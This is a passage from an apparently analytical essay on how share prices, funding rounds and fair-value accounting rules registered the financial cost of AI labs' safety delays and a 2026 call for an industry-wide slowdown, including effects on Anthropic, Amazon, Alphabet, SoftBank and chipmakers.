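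Security shares jumped the same day, with Cloudflare up 11.9%, Palo Alto Networks 10.1%, Zscaler 8.8% and CrowdStrike 8.3%. Traders were clearly reacting to something like a threat to encryption, which could bring these companies a lot of business. A six-week delay to a Claude model is an unlikely reason to buy their shares.

Anthropic's shares also rose on 3 December, reaching a record $123.18 after large technology companies called for faster adoption of quantum-resistant encryption. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks were each up about 17% around midday. EconoTimes reported no new delay at Anthropic, so its shares could evidently rise sharply without one. This makes the cryptography explanation for the 30 November gain more plausible, but doesn't show how much of that gain it accounts for.

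Anthropic's shares were also recovering from a steep fall. On Wednesday 25 November they had closed at about $82.79, just under the offer price of $83. They rose 28.6% over the next two sessions, and more than a third of that gain came on Friday, before the essay. 정 reported that bargain hunters had been buying because the shares had fallen below the offer price. The wider market was also recovering, at the end of the worst November for the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq since 2008.

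The essay itself may have helped the share price for reasons other than caution. Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", which would have relieved anyone who feared an open-ended halt. Johnson thought he was suggesting that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it. Amodei also proposed laws that would slow every frontier company, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. If investors thought such laws were now more likely, they could expect rivals to take less business from Anthropic during its delays.

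More than one of these explanations could be true, and a single day's return can't show how much each contributed to the gain. Still, the size of the rise is some evidence about the cost of the delay. If the delay alone had lowered Anthropic's value by 5.25%, the average in Hendricks and Singhal's study, everything else would have had to raise it by almost 20 points more than the Nasdaq. That is possible for such a volatile share, but it seems unlikely. A cost of 1% or 2% could easily have gone unnoticed. Investors don't seem to have regarded the delay as a serious blow, but the evidence is poor for the much stronger claim that they saw it as worth $177 billion.

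At present there is only one announcement, from a company that had been listed for eleven days. With 8 points of noise in each announcement, researchers would need about 60 to distinguish an average loss of 2% from zero, and about nine for a loss of 5.25%. If frontier companies' shares became less volatile and the noise fell to 3 points, about nine would be enough to detect the 2% loss.

### Delays without a quoted price

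Earlier delays at Anthropic don't add much, because the only prices available come from funding rounds and private deals weeks or months apart.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general sale in April 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, it was the first model the company had publicly called too risky to release. Nolan thought the decision could benefit the company in the long run.

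The official valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, but growth in sales is enough to explain that. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, of $14 billion at the February round and more than $47 billion in May. Revenue therefore grew faster than the valuation, and the amount investors paid for each dollar of annualised revenue fell from roughly $27 to no more than $21. That drop doesn't show that withholding Mythos did any harm either, since investors often pay a lower multiple of revenue as a company grows.

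The June case could have been a better test. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Because the government chose the date, investors would have had less reason to see the withdrawal as a sign of management's caution. The withdrawal also affected models already available, so any loss of income would have started at once.

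Anthropic was still private, so its shares had no quoted price. The nearest prices are the May valuation and the $1.2 trillion implied by a few private deals in July. The second is 24% higher, which suggests that a withdrawal of less than three weeks did no lasting damage to investors' opinion of the company. We can't tell from this what investors thought on 12 June, when they didn't know how long the withdrawal would last. A quoted price might have fallen sharply that day and recovered by July. Investors would also have learned from the withdrawal that the government was prepared to take models off the market, which could lower the value of future models as well as the two in question.

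OpenAI's reported pause in September 2026 is even harder to assess. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wrote that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down that autumn about as much as Anthropic. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so there is no daily return to compare with the market's.

### An imagined pause

In April 2026, months before Anthropic's real delay, a forum post written as a news report described a pause at the company that never took place. The post mixed real facts, such as the $380 billion valuation, with invented quotations and price falls, so a reader who sees one of the invented figures alone could easily mistake it for evidence.

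In the story, Anthropic stops training new models because its safety techniques are not good enough, and it gives no date for starting again. Within two days, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, loses 8.3% of its value, and Alphabet loses 3.9%. AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion altogether. Trading in Anthropic's private shares freezes, and analysts expect the price to be 50% to 70% lower if trading resumes.

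Nvidia actually rose 1.37% on 30 November, and Alphabet rose 7.4%. The writer may still have judged investors correctly, because the imagined pause had no end date and the reason for it was alarming in itself, while the real pause was short and the company denied that anything had gone wrong.

Under the formula for time cost, the loss depends heavily on the length of the pause. If a company's whole value depends on the delayed models, and the discount rate and erosion by rivals together come to 60% a year, a pause of 14 months to two years would reduce that value by 50% to 70%. A six-week pause would reduce it by 6.7%. The imagined fall in Anthropic's value is therefore not absurd if investors expect the pause to last well over a year.

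The losses at other companies depend on the further assumption that the pause would spread. If Anthropic alone stopped training, its rivals might buy the chips it no longer needed and take over some of its customers. Nvidia would lose far more if investors expected the whole industry to stop. Chip shares did fall in September 2026, after Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown.

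## What a call for an industry-wide slowdown did to prices

Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September 2026, asking AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, summarised his plan as independent monitoring of models during development, industry-wide regulation and worldwide regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, agreed with him before markets reopened.

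Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a quoted share price yet, so investors who wanted to act on the news on Monday 14 September had to trade shares of related companies, such as the two labs' suppliers, competitors and backers.

### Who fell and who rose

The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment, had its largest one-day fall since 1 July, according to 21世纪经济报道's *美股半导体股全线大跌，康宁重挫13%，英特尔、美光科技、SK海力士跌超5%* (2026). SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, fell even further. But shares in several of the chipmakers' biggest customers rose, as did shares in software and security companies.

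Some reports that day gave closing prices and others gave prices from the middle of trading, so the table separates them.

| Type of company | Share or index | At the close | Earlier that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Philadelphia semiconductor index | −5.9% | about −6% |
| Chips | Nvidia | −3.4% | beyond −4% |
| Chips | AMD | −4% | beyond −6% |
| Memory chips | SK Hynix (in Seoul) | beyond −6% | −5.3% |
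| Backer of OpenAI | SoftBank (in Tokyo) | −10.7% | −13% |
| Large buyer of computing | Alphabet | +3.1% | almost +2% |
| Large buyer of computing | Meta | +2.7% | +1.4% |
| Large buyer of computing | Microsoft | +2.0% | +1.6% |
| Large buyer of computing | Amazon | −1.3% | −1.6% |
| Software | Autodesk | +7.8% | |
| Security | Global X cybersecurity fund | +10.7% | |

Most of the closing figures come from a Chinese market report, 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁* (2026). The others come from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) for SoftBank and Autodesk; The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) for AMD; Sunil for SK Hynix; and 21世纪经济报道 for the security fund. The earlier figures come from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) for the large buyers; 第一财经's *费城半导体指数大跌近6%*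 (2026) for US chip shares; 凤凰网's *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%* (2026) for SK Hynix; and Stanciuc's *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (2026) for SoftBank.

Anyone who relied on the morning's figures would have overstated AMD's loss by about half and understated Meta's gain by about the same proportion.

### Why customers rose while suppliers fell

A shared slowdown spares developers most of the loss to rivals, the term c in the time-cost formula. But a chipmaker sells to all the developers, so it stands to lose more from a shared slowdown than from a delay at one of them.

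How much a chipmaker would lose depends on what slows down. A company that delays only a model's release has already used the chips to train it, and extra safety testing needs computing power too. 金融界 therefore expected late releases to postpone software income but do little damage to chip sales. Slower growth in training would matter more, but the number of training runs is a poor measure of computing use. A company that trains four models a year on 100,000 chips each uses the same amount of computing as one that trains two on 200,000 each, if all the runs last equally long. The main danger for suppliers is that the big technology companies cut their spending on data centres, and 金融界 saw no sign of that yet.

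Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought such cuts would follow if AI progress really slowed. He told Roytburg that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would keep building data centres as long as AI kept improving quickly, but could otherwise stop and "just digest what they have". Their income could keep growing while their spending fell. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which left it with much more cash because it could keep using the ones it had.

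Suppose a cloud company earns $100 billion a year from its operations and spends $80 billion of that on data centres, leaving $20 billion. If it halves that spending and its income holds up, it has $60 billion left, and its suppliers lose $40 billion in sales.

Amazon doesn't fit this argument well. Its shares fell even though Luria named it as one of the companies that could stop building. Rising fuel prices may have been part of the reason, since Amazon also has a huge delivery business.

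Luria doubted that a slowdown was under way. The AI companies had not announced a moratorium on training, and he thought either all of them would slow down or none would. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS was also sceptical, because leading AI companies had only recently committed to large new investments in infrastructure. But he called the debate a significant new risk for chipmakers, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026), because investors already expected the infrastructure build-out to go extremely well.

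Investors could share these doubts and still sell. If a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by a hypothetical 40%, a 3.4% fall means only that traders thought a slowdown had become 8.5 percentage points more likely. President Trump may have limited the fall by dismissing the calls for new controls, which made a government-imposed slowdown less likely.

The technology analyst Dan Ives explained the gains differently. He wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other model developers could use the time to catch up, and that Chinese companies were not slowing down. On this view, c is not zero because some developers do not slow down, and demand for chips holds up because other buyers keep buying them.

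The rises at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fit both explanations. Ives's explanation fits the software shares better because, as Choe noted, many of them had fallen earlier on fears that AI-powered competitors would take their business. But it doesn't explain why investors sold Nvidia.

Spending plans are a better test of whether a slowdown has begun than one day's share prices. By 22 October, Meta had raised the low end of its 2026 capital spending forecast by $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026), so at least one of the large buyers had not stopped building. This suggests that Luria was right to doubt that the slowdown had begun. It doesn't refute his prediction of a halt, which he expected only if AI progress slowed.

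### Oil, interest rates and the following weeks

Investors had other worries on 14 September. An attack had shut down an important Saudi pipeline, and Brent crude was above $108 a barrel when Roytburg wrote that morning. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5% for the first time in almost three years. Traders put the chance of a rise in US interest rates that Wednesday at 88%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Higher rates tend to hurt shares whose value depends on profits far in the future, including those of most AI companies.

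These worries don't explain the pattern very well, though. Much of the bad news was already in prices by Friday, and oil ended Monday up only 1% and the ten-year yield up only 0.02 percentage points, at 4.98%. Both eased during the day, and the Nasdaq recovered more than half of its early loss of 1.3%. But the semiconductor index, down 6% shortly after the opening (每日经济新闻, *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点*, 2026), was still down 5.9% at the close. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, which would be strange if fear of interest rates had driven the day's trading.

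The broader market soon made up its losses, though the Dow Jones index of large companies first fell another 328 points on Tuesday. *Dow Loses 328 Points While Waiting for the Fed* (Dittman, 2026) attributed that fall to oil, bond yields and the coming decision on interest rates. On Thursday the semiconductor index rose 3.1%, AMD more than 6% and the chip designer Arm more than 8% (界面新闻, *美股收盘：纳指、标普500指数涨超1%，AI硬件股、芯片半导体股大涨*, 2026). The central bank had met the day before, so the rebound may have had as much to do with interest rates as with AI.

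By 23 September the S&P 500 was 0.6% and the Nasdaq 2.3% higher than before Amodei's essay, judging by the closing levels in 21世纪经济报道's *谷歌市值一夜跌近9400亿元，美股存储芯片下挫，金银油集体拉升* (2026). But Alphabet lost almost 940 billion yuan (well over $100 billion) in market value in that single day.

Chip shares later had worse days without any new call for a slowdown. On 22 October the semiconductor index fell 6.7% because investors doubted that heavy spending on AI would pay off, EconoTimes reported. At the end of October, weak results from Intel and Amazon set off another sell-off, according to Morningstar's *Semiconductor Stocks Fall as Intel Earnings Trigger Broad Tech Selloff* (2026). On 5 November the index was briefly down more than 10%, according to Reuters' *Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade* (2026).

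A fall of 5.9% was therefore within the range of chip-share falls that autumn, so its size alone is weak evidence that Amodei caused it. The split between suppliers and customers is better evidence. When investors doubted the payoff from AI spending on 22 October, the Nasdaq fell 2.6% along with the chip shares. On 14 September, chip shares fell nearly as much, but the Nasdaq fell only 0.6%.

### Losses for people who do not decide

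Anthropic and OpenAI decide when to train their next models. Suppliers such as Nvidia and SK Hynix, and investors such as SoftBank, can try to influence those decisions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's shareholders had no share price to look at that Monday, while falls in SK Hynix and Samsung shares pulled South Korea's main index down 3.3%. The public record of what the slowdown call "cost" therefore consisted mostly of falls in other companies' share prices.

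Debt makes such losses larger in percentage terms. Suppose an investment company owns $100 billion of shares and owes $40 billion, so its own shareholders' stake is worth $60 billion. If the investments fall by 10%, the debt stays the same and the stake falls to $50 billion, a loss of almost 17%.

SoftBank had borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI. Stanciuc reported that its investment in the company was due to reach nearly $65 billion by October, and that it had raised about $37 billion from bonds and loans during 2026. One of its loans, for $10 billion, was a margin loan backed by its OpenAI stake. A margin lender can usually demand more collateral or early repayment if the stake loses too much value, which may force the borrower to sell assets at a bad time. SoftBank also had to find buyers for its next bonds, and they would want to know when OpenAI might start returning cash.

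It is hard to say how much of SoftBank's fall came from the slowdown call, because Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027, which postponed a large payday for its early investors. The two pieces of news were partly connected, since he gave worries about AI safety as one of the reasons, according to 凤凰网. SoftBank's shares had also risen 22% the week before, according to *SoftBank-Aktie -14%* (2026). Even after losing 10.7%, they were about 9% higher than ten days earlier.

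Ordinary investors had borrowed too. US investors' margin debt, the money owed to brokers for shares bought on credit, had grown by 77% in 14 months to more than $1.5 trillion, according to 21世纪经济报道. Some of these investors may have had to sell when prices fell, whatever they thought about AI. A slowdown could cause large, visible losses among people who had no say in it, and their complaints could reach developers and the government long before anyone knew whether the slowdown had prevented any harm.

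### Were the billions destroyed or transferred?

AsiaAI.FYI's *SoftBank and Kioxia Drop on US AI Warnings* (2026) covered SoftBank and Kioxia, a Japanese maker of memory chips, under the headline "US AI Safety Warning Wipes Billions From SoftBank and Kioxia". Tiarsmith (2026) wrote in *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls After Three AI Chiefs* that billions had "shifted away from chips and toward software". The headline suggests that the world became poorer, while Tiarsmith's wording suggests that some shareholders gained what others lost.

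The example of the cloud company that cancels $40 billion of data centres shows how much of a loss is a transfer. If its suppliers would have spent $16 billion making the equipment, they lose $24 billion of profit. The cloud company saves $40 billion but gives up what the data centres would have earned after running costs. The table shows what shareholders gain or lose for different values of those earnings, in today's money.

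| Earnings given up | Cloud company | Suppliers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | +$24 billion | −$24 billion | 0 |
| $30 billion | +$10 billion | −$24 billion | −$14 billion |
| $40 billion | 0 | −$24 billion | −$24 billion |
| $50 billion | −$10 billion | −$24 billion | −$34 billion |

In the top row, the suppliers' entire $24 billion loss is a transfer to the cloud company's shareholders. In the second row, $10 billion is a transfer and $14 billion is a real loss to shareholders as a group. In the bottom two rows, none of it is a transfer. A headline about the suppliers would report $24 billion "wiped out" in every row.

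Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose on 14 September, which suggests that investors had something like the first two rows in mind. They may have thought these companies were building data centres mainly to keep up with each other, so that much of the new capacity would only have moved customers from one company to another. If Ives was right that the shares rose because the companies had a chance to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, then shareholders in those two lost value that no market recorded that day.

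The index totals also suggest that gains at some companies offset much of the losses at others. An index of seven large US technology companies, including Nvidia, rose 0.07%, so gains and losses within that group almost exactly cancelled out. The S&P 500 fell 0.5%. However, neither index includes SoftBank, SK Hynix or Samsung, and a South Korean saver who owns SK Hynix but not Alphabet gets nothing from Alphabet's rise.

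Some of the gains are weak evidence of whether society was better off. Shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta rose by 12% to 14%, APA reported. Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Such a warning can raise a security company's share price because its customers expect more attacks, which would harm everyone else.

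Share prices also leave out most of the harm that a delay would avert, and what users would lose if better AI services arrived later. An estimate of the cost to society would have to add both to the last column of the table. The total drop in value of the shares that fell is not a good estimate of what shareholders lost either, and most of that drop was only on paper, because the cloud companies had not cancelled the orders.

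## How the price enters investors' accounts

When Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 on 30 November, Amazon's stake in the company gained about $28 billion in value. Amazon's quarterly accounts will use the share price on 31 December, so the gain won't appear in them if the shares have fallen back by then. An index fund that held Anthropic shares had to recalculate its own value on the evening of 30 November.

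After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the $83 offer price, Amazon's stake was worth $161 billion and Google's was worth $147 billion. Amazon also has convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for more shares. The table shows how the $14.57 rise in the share price affects different holders' accounts, assuming the price holds until the end of the quarter and Amazon keeps its current accounting methods.

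| Holder | Holding | Gain | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.94 billion shares | $28 billion | Quarterly profit |
| Amazon | Notes convertible into about 1.54 billion shares | $22 billion | Shareholders' equity, outside profit |
| Alphabet (Google's owner) | 1.77 billion shares | $26 billion | Quarterly profit |
| Imaginary index fund | 1 million shares | $14.6 million | The fund's value that evening |

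Judging by the percentages in *Amazon and Google Are Sitting on a $411 Billion Anthropic Windfall* (Ehsan, 2026), Alphabet's gain was about 0.7% of its market value, or about a tenth of that day's rise in its share price.

### Three levels of fair value

The US accounting standard on fair value, Topic 820, ranks the evidence a holder can use. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the US securities regulator for the first quarter, describes the same three levels:

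- **Level 1** is a quoted price for an identical asset in an active market. The holder multiplies it by the number of shares.
- **Level 2** covers other prices that people can observe, such as a quote for a similar asset, or for the same asset in a market with little trading.
- **Level 3** is an estimate that depends on the holder's own assumptions, for example about future income or the date of a stock market listing.

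At the end of March, Amazon had $2.8 billion of shares at Level 1 and about $90 billion of shares and notes in private companies, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI. Its adjustments to the value of the private holdings count as Level 3, even when they follow a funding round with a published price. Investors in a round buy one class of share with its own rights, so Amazon has to use that price to estimate the value of the class it owns.

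The listing made valuing the stake easier, though not automatic. Amazon owns nonvoting Class N shares, but the shares listed on the Nasdaq are Class A. Its accountants may therefore classify the stake as Level 2, using the Class A price as the quote for a similar share. Ehsan expects Amazon and Alphabet to mark their stakes to the market price either way.

Amazon could not sell its whole stake at that price. It holds 1.94 billion shares, which is more than the 1.127 billion that Anthropic sold in its offering and almost six times as many as investors traded on 30 November. Selling them all would push the price down far, but under Topic 820 a holder can't deduct anything for the size of its stake. Ehsan reported that most existing holders had also agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and some large ones for up to a year. Since 2024, US listed companies have had to ignore such agreements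 when they measure fair value.

### Private shares at an old price

US companies normally have to include changes in the fair value of their shareholdings in profit. But the accounting standard Topic 321 lets them record shares without a quoted price at cost. They then change the figure only when they observe an orderly sale of the same or similar shares in that company, or when the shares have lost value and need writing down. Amazon uses this option for its Anthropic preferred stock, according to its filing.

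With this method, values change in jumps. Amazon recorded the stock at $32.0 billion at the end of March and then bought another $5 billion of it. If it paid roughly the February price, its stock was worth $37.0 billion at that price. The May funding round valued Anthropic at $900 billion before the new cash, 2.37 times the $380 billion in February. At that ratio, Amazon's stock would be worth about $87.6 billion, a gain of about $50.6 billion. Amazon's adjustment for the second quarter was "approximately $50.5 billion", according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

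The US government had made Anthropic withdraw two models on 12 June, and they were still unavailable when Amazon closed its books on 30 June. The close match suggests that Amazon deducted nothing for this. It had no newer sale to go by, and it evidently did not think the stock needed writing down. If Anthropic had been listed, Amazon would have had to use the share price on 30 June, including any effect of the withdrawal.

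Price increases can also go unrecorded. In July, a few private deals implied a value for Anthropic 24% above the May round. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon's gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026 came to $62.9 billion. Amazon's adjustments for the first two quarters account for $62.8 billion of that, so it recorded almost nothing in the third quarter. Companies must make a reasonable effort to find relevant sales, but they don't have to find every private deal.

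### Amazon's 2026 profits

Amazon (2026) reported a net profit of $62.6 billion for the second quarter, including $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic. Tax takes about a quarter of such gains, judging by the extra $15.9 billion Amazon set aside for it in the first half of the year. Without the non-operating income, Amazon's net profit would have been about $23 billion. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) warned in *Amazon postQ* that the amount by which Amazon beat forecasts "should be viewed in context".

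| Quarter | Operating income | Pre-tax gain from Anthropic | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $17.4 billion | $9.5 billion | $21.2 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $23.9 billion | about $16.8 billion | $30.3 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $27.5 billion | about $50.5 billion | $62.6 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $28.1 billion | almost none | $20.7 billion |

Operating income, which excludes the Anthropic gains, rose steadily over these quarters. Net profit tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, then fell by two-thirds.

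Amazon's third-quarter profit fell 2.4% in 2026, which the company attributed mainly to the $9.5 billion Anthropic gain in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Without that gain, the 2025 profit would have been about $14 billion, so the rest of the company earned almost 50% more in 2026. Part of that increase arose because large legal and severance costs had reduced the 2025 profit and did not recur.

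Amazon's shares fell more than 6% in after-hours trading that day (ABC News, *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates*, 2026). The missing gain is unlikely to explain the drop, since the 2025 figure was already public. Amazon had also missed analysts' forecasts and given a cautious sales outlook.

### Gains that bypass profit

Amazon accounts for the convertible notes it holds differently from its shares. It records the notes on its balance sheet at fair value, but changes in that value go directly into shareholders' equity as "accumulated other comprehensive income". These changes don't affect profit until Amazon sells the notes or converts them into shares. US rules allow this for debt that a company might sell but does not trade actively.

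Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. By the end of March 2026, the notes it had not yet converted were worth $42.2 billion, including $36.3 billion of unrealised gains that had never appeared in profit. When Amazon converted other notes in the first quarter of 2026, it moved a gain of about $4.5 billion from equity into profit, although the notes had gained most of that value before the quarter began.

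The two methods also reflect news at different speeds. Amazon had to wait for the February funding round before raising the value of its preferred stock, which it increased by about 80% in the first quarter. The remaining notes rose by only about 3% that quarter, although their value depended on the same company. Amazon's estimate for the notes takes account of "anticipated securities offerings", so its December estimate had probably already included most of the rise.

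If news of a delay had reduced Anthropic's value while it was private, Amazon could have lowered its estimate of what its Anthropic notes were worth at the end of that quarter. But Amazon's profit might not have changed until Anthropic's next funding round, and by then other news would also have affected the price.

### What a 10% fall would do

Suppose Anthropic's share price starts a quarter at $106.45, the closing price on 30 November, and ends it 10% lower. Amazon's Anthropic shares lose $20.7 billion, or about $15.5 billion after tax at 25%. If the rest of Amazon earns as much as in the third quarter of 2026, the company's profit falls 75%, from $20.7 billion to $5.2 billion. The notes lose $16 billion before tax, which reduces equity but not profit.

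Amazon's shareholders would lose much less than the drop in profit suggests. *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* (Liverance, 2026) puts the value of the Anthropic shares, at the offer price, at about $15 for each Amazon share, or 5.5% of Amazon's market value. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value should therefore lower Amazon's by a little over half a percent, or about 1% including the notes. The effect on profit looks large because it compares a change in the value of an asset built up over years with three months of earnings.

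In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost $1.78 per Anthropic share if rivals eroded the new model's advantage at 50% a year. That would reduce Amazon's after-tax profit by about $2.6 billion, or one-eighth of its third-quarter profit. If rivals eroded none of the advantage, the reduction would be about 2%.

Neither figure would be easy to spot in Amazon's next report, because Amazon last adjusted its preferred stock to the May price, which is far below $106.45. Even if a delay cut Anthropic's share price by 10% in December, Amazon would still report a large gain for the quarter. To see how much the delay had reduced that gain, an investor would have to know what the share price would have been otherwise.

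The delay might not affect Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, "regardless of actual usage", Lichtenberg reported. If Anthropic starts a training run six weeks late, both suppliers can still collect these minimum payments, even though their stakes in Anthropic may lose value.

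Alphabet follows the same US rules as Amazon and had reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake before the listing. A 10% fall from $106.45 would cost it about $19 billion before tax, which is only about half a percent of its market value.

### SoftBank and the international rules

SoftBank uses international accounting standards. One of them, IFRS 9, requires it to estimate the fair value of its OpenAI shares at the end of every quarter. It can use cost only in the limited cases where cost is the best estimate of fair value. American standards, by contrast, give companies the option of leaving private shares at cost until somebody trades them.

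Under IFRS 9, a company that buys shares it doesn't intend to trade can choose at purchase to keep all later changes in their value out of profit permanently. SoftBank includes changes in the value of its OpenAI stake in its profit. In the quarter to September 2025, it reported a net profit of about 2.5 trillion yen, much of it due to the rise in OpenAI's value.

Amazon also bought $15 billion of OpenAI shares in early 2026 and accounts for them in the same way as its Anthropic preferred stock. After the call for a slowdown in September 2026, SoftBank had to estimate what its OpenAI shares would have fetched on 30 September, just over two weeks later. Under its method, Amazon only had to check whether anyone had sold similar shares, or whether OpenAI's prospects had become bad enough to require a write-down.

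SoftBank's method is more complete, but it relies heavily on judgement. One accountant could start from the price in OpenAI's last funding round and adjust it for the fall in listed technology shares since then. Another could forecast OpenAI's income and assume some of it arrives later because of a slowdown. Accountants who disagree about how long the slowdown will last may get very different values, and nobody can check those values against a market price.

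Even if SoftBank's OpenAI shares were worth only the nearly $65 billion it was due to have invested by October, a 10% write-down would mean a loss of about $6.5 billion.

### Why Anthropic's rising value produced a loss

Convertible notes have the opposite effect on the company that issues them. Suppose a company borrows $100 and lets the lender exchange the loan for 20 shares, at a fixed price of $5 each. If the share price rises to $50, those shares are worth $1,000, and so is the company's obligation. If the company measures the notes at fair value, it reports a loss of $900, although it has paid nobody and its business may be doing very well.

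Changes in the fair value of notes, derivatives and SAFEs accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). A SAFE is an agreement to give an investor shares later in return for cash now.

Anthropic's ordinary business lost only $693 million in those six months, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Excluding share-based pay and non-cash donations, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

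The $72.4 billion did matter to Anthropic's other shareholders. Ehsan reported that Amazon can convert some of its notes at about $2.09 a share and others at about $5.05. When it does, Anthropic issues shares for a small fraction of their market price, so the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company and give up some of the benefit of its growth. But earlier shareholders had agreed to this when Anthropic needed the money, and people who bought shares in November could read how many new shares the notes would create. Mowshowitz regards the notes as already converted for practical purposes.

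Anthropic's loss also had no matching profit at Amazon. As the notes rose in value, Anthropic had to include the increase in its reported loss, while Amazon recorded its gain directly in equity. Adding the two companies' profits together would therefore include the loss but leave out the gain, even though Anthropic's liability on the notes was exactly Amazon's asset.

A delay could even increase Anthropic's reported profit. If the share price falls by $1.78 and Anthropic still measures Amazon's remaining notes at fair value, its obligation shrinks by about $2.7 billion. Anthropic reports that amount as a gain, although its shareholders have lost $24 billion. Banks reported similar gains during the 2008 financial crisis, when the market value of their debt fell because investors feared the banks would fail.

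### Pension and index funds

People who save through a fund see only the value of their units. A US mutual fund calculates this value every trading day from the closing prices of the listed shares it holds. The value has to be reasonably up to date to be fair to investors. If a fund kept valuing its Anthropic shares at last month's price after bad news, anyone who sold units would receive too much, at the expense of those who stayed.

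Most index funds hold companies in proportion to the value of the shares that the public can trade. On 30 November, all of Anthropic's shares were worth $1.42 trillion, but the shares sold in its offering were worth $120 billion. If only the offered shares count, Anthropic would make up 0.2% of a hypothetical index worth $60 trillion. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that follows this index would have about $200 in Anthropic and would have gained $27 from that day's 15.9% rise.

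She would probably have a similar amount in Anthropic through Amazon. If Amazon made up 4% of the index, she would own $4,000 of its shares, and about 5.5% of that, or $220, would come from Amazon's stake in Anthropic. She had some of this exposure long before the listing. Her statement doesn't show either amount separately, or how much of a day's change was due to a delayed model.

Many pension funds also own private shares through investment firms, which often report values months late. Workers whose pensions depend on their salary and years of service may not see these values, because their employer has promised them a fixed amount. The employer and the fund's trustees see whether the assets still cover the promised pensions, and the employer may have to contribute more if the assets lose a lot of value.

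Losses spread this thinly are unlikely to make many savers demand that Anthropic move faster. SoftBank has far more reason to care about a slowdown because so much of its money is in one AI company.

### The argument over fair value since 2008

Fair value accounting became controversial in the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had to report large losses on mortgage investments that hardly anyone wanted to buy. Critics said the accounting made the crisis worse by forcing banks to sell.

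Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $92 of debt, which leaves $8 of capital, and regulators require capital equal to 8% of assets. If the market price of its assets falls by 2%, it has $98 of assets and $6 of capital. To get back to 8%, it has to shrink to $75 of assets, so it sells $23 worth and repays debt. Its sales push prices down further, and other banks that own similar assets then have to report losses and sell too.

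Plantin, Sapra and Shin (2008), in *Marking-to-Market*, showed with a mathematical model that the problem can start before a bank is short of capital. If each holder expects others to sell and depress the price, it has a reason to sell first. The damage is greatest for long-lived assets that are hard to trade. But they found that valuing assets at their original cost also distorts decisions, because managers may sell their best investments to report the gain.

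Defenders reply that a bank is poorer when its investments lose value, whether or not it reports the loss. Hiding the loss may only leave lenders unsure of the bank's condition. The US Securities and Exchange Commission studied the question for Congress and concluded in December 2008 that bad loans and a loss of confidence had caused that year's bank failures, and that fair value accounting had not played a meaningful role. Laux and Leuz (2010), in *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, also found little evidence that it had been a major cause. Banks recorded most of their loans at cost, and the rules let them depart from prices set in distressed sales.

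The critics' argument that a lower price forces investors to sell is weak for Amazon and Alphabet, because neither has to hold capital against its Anthropic shares as a bank would. It applies better to SoftBank, which has a loan backed by OpenAI shares, and to investors who bought AI shares with borrowed money.

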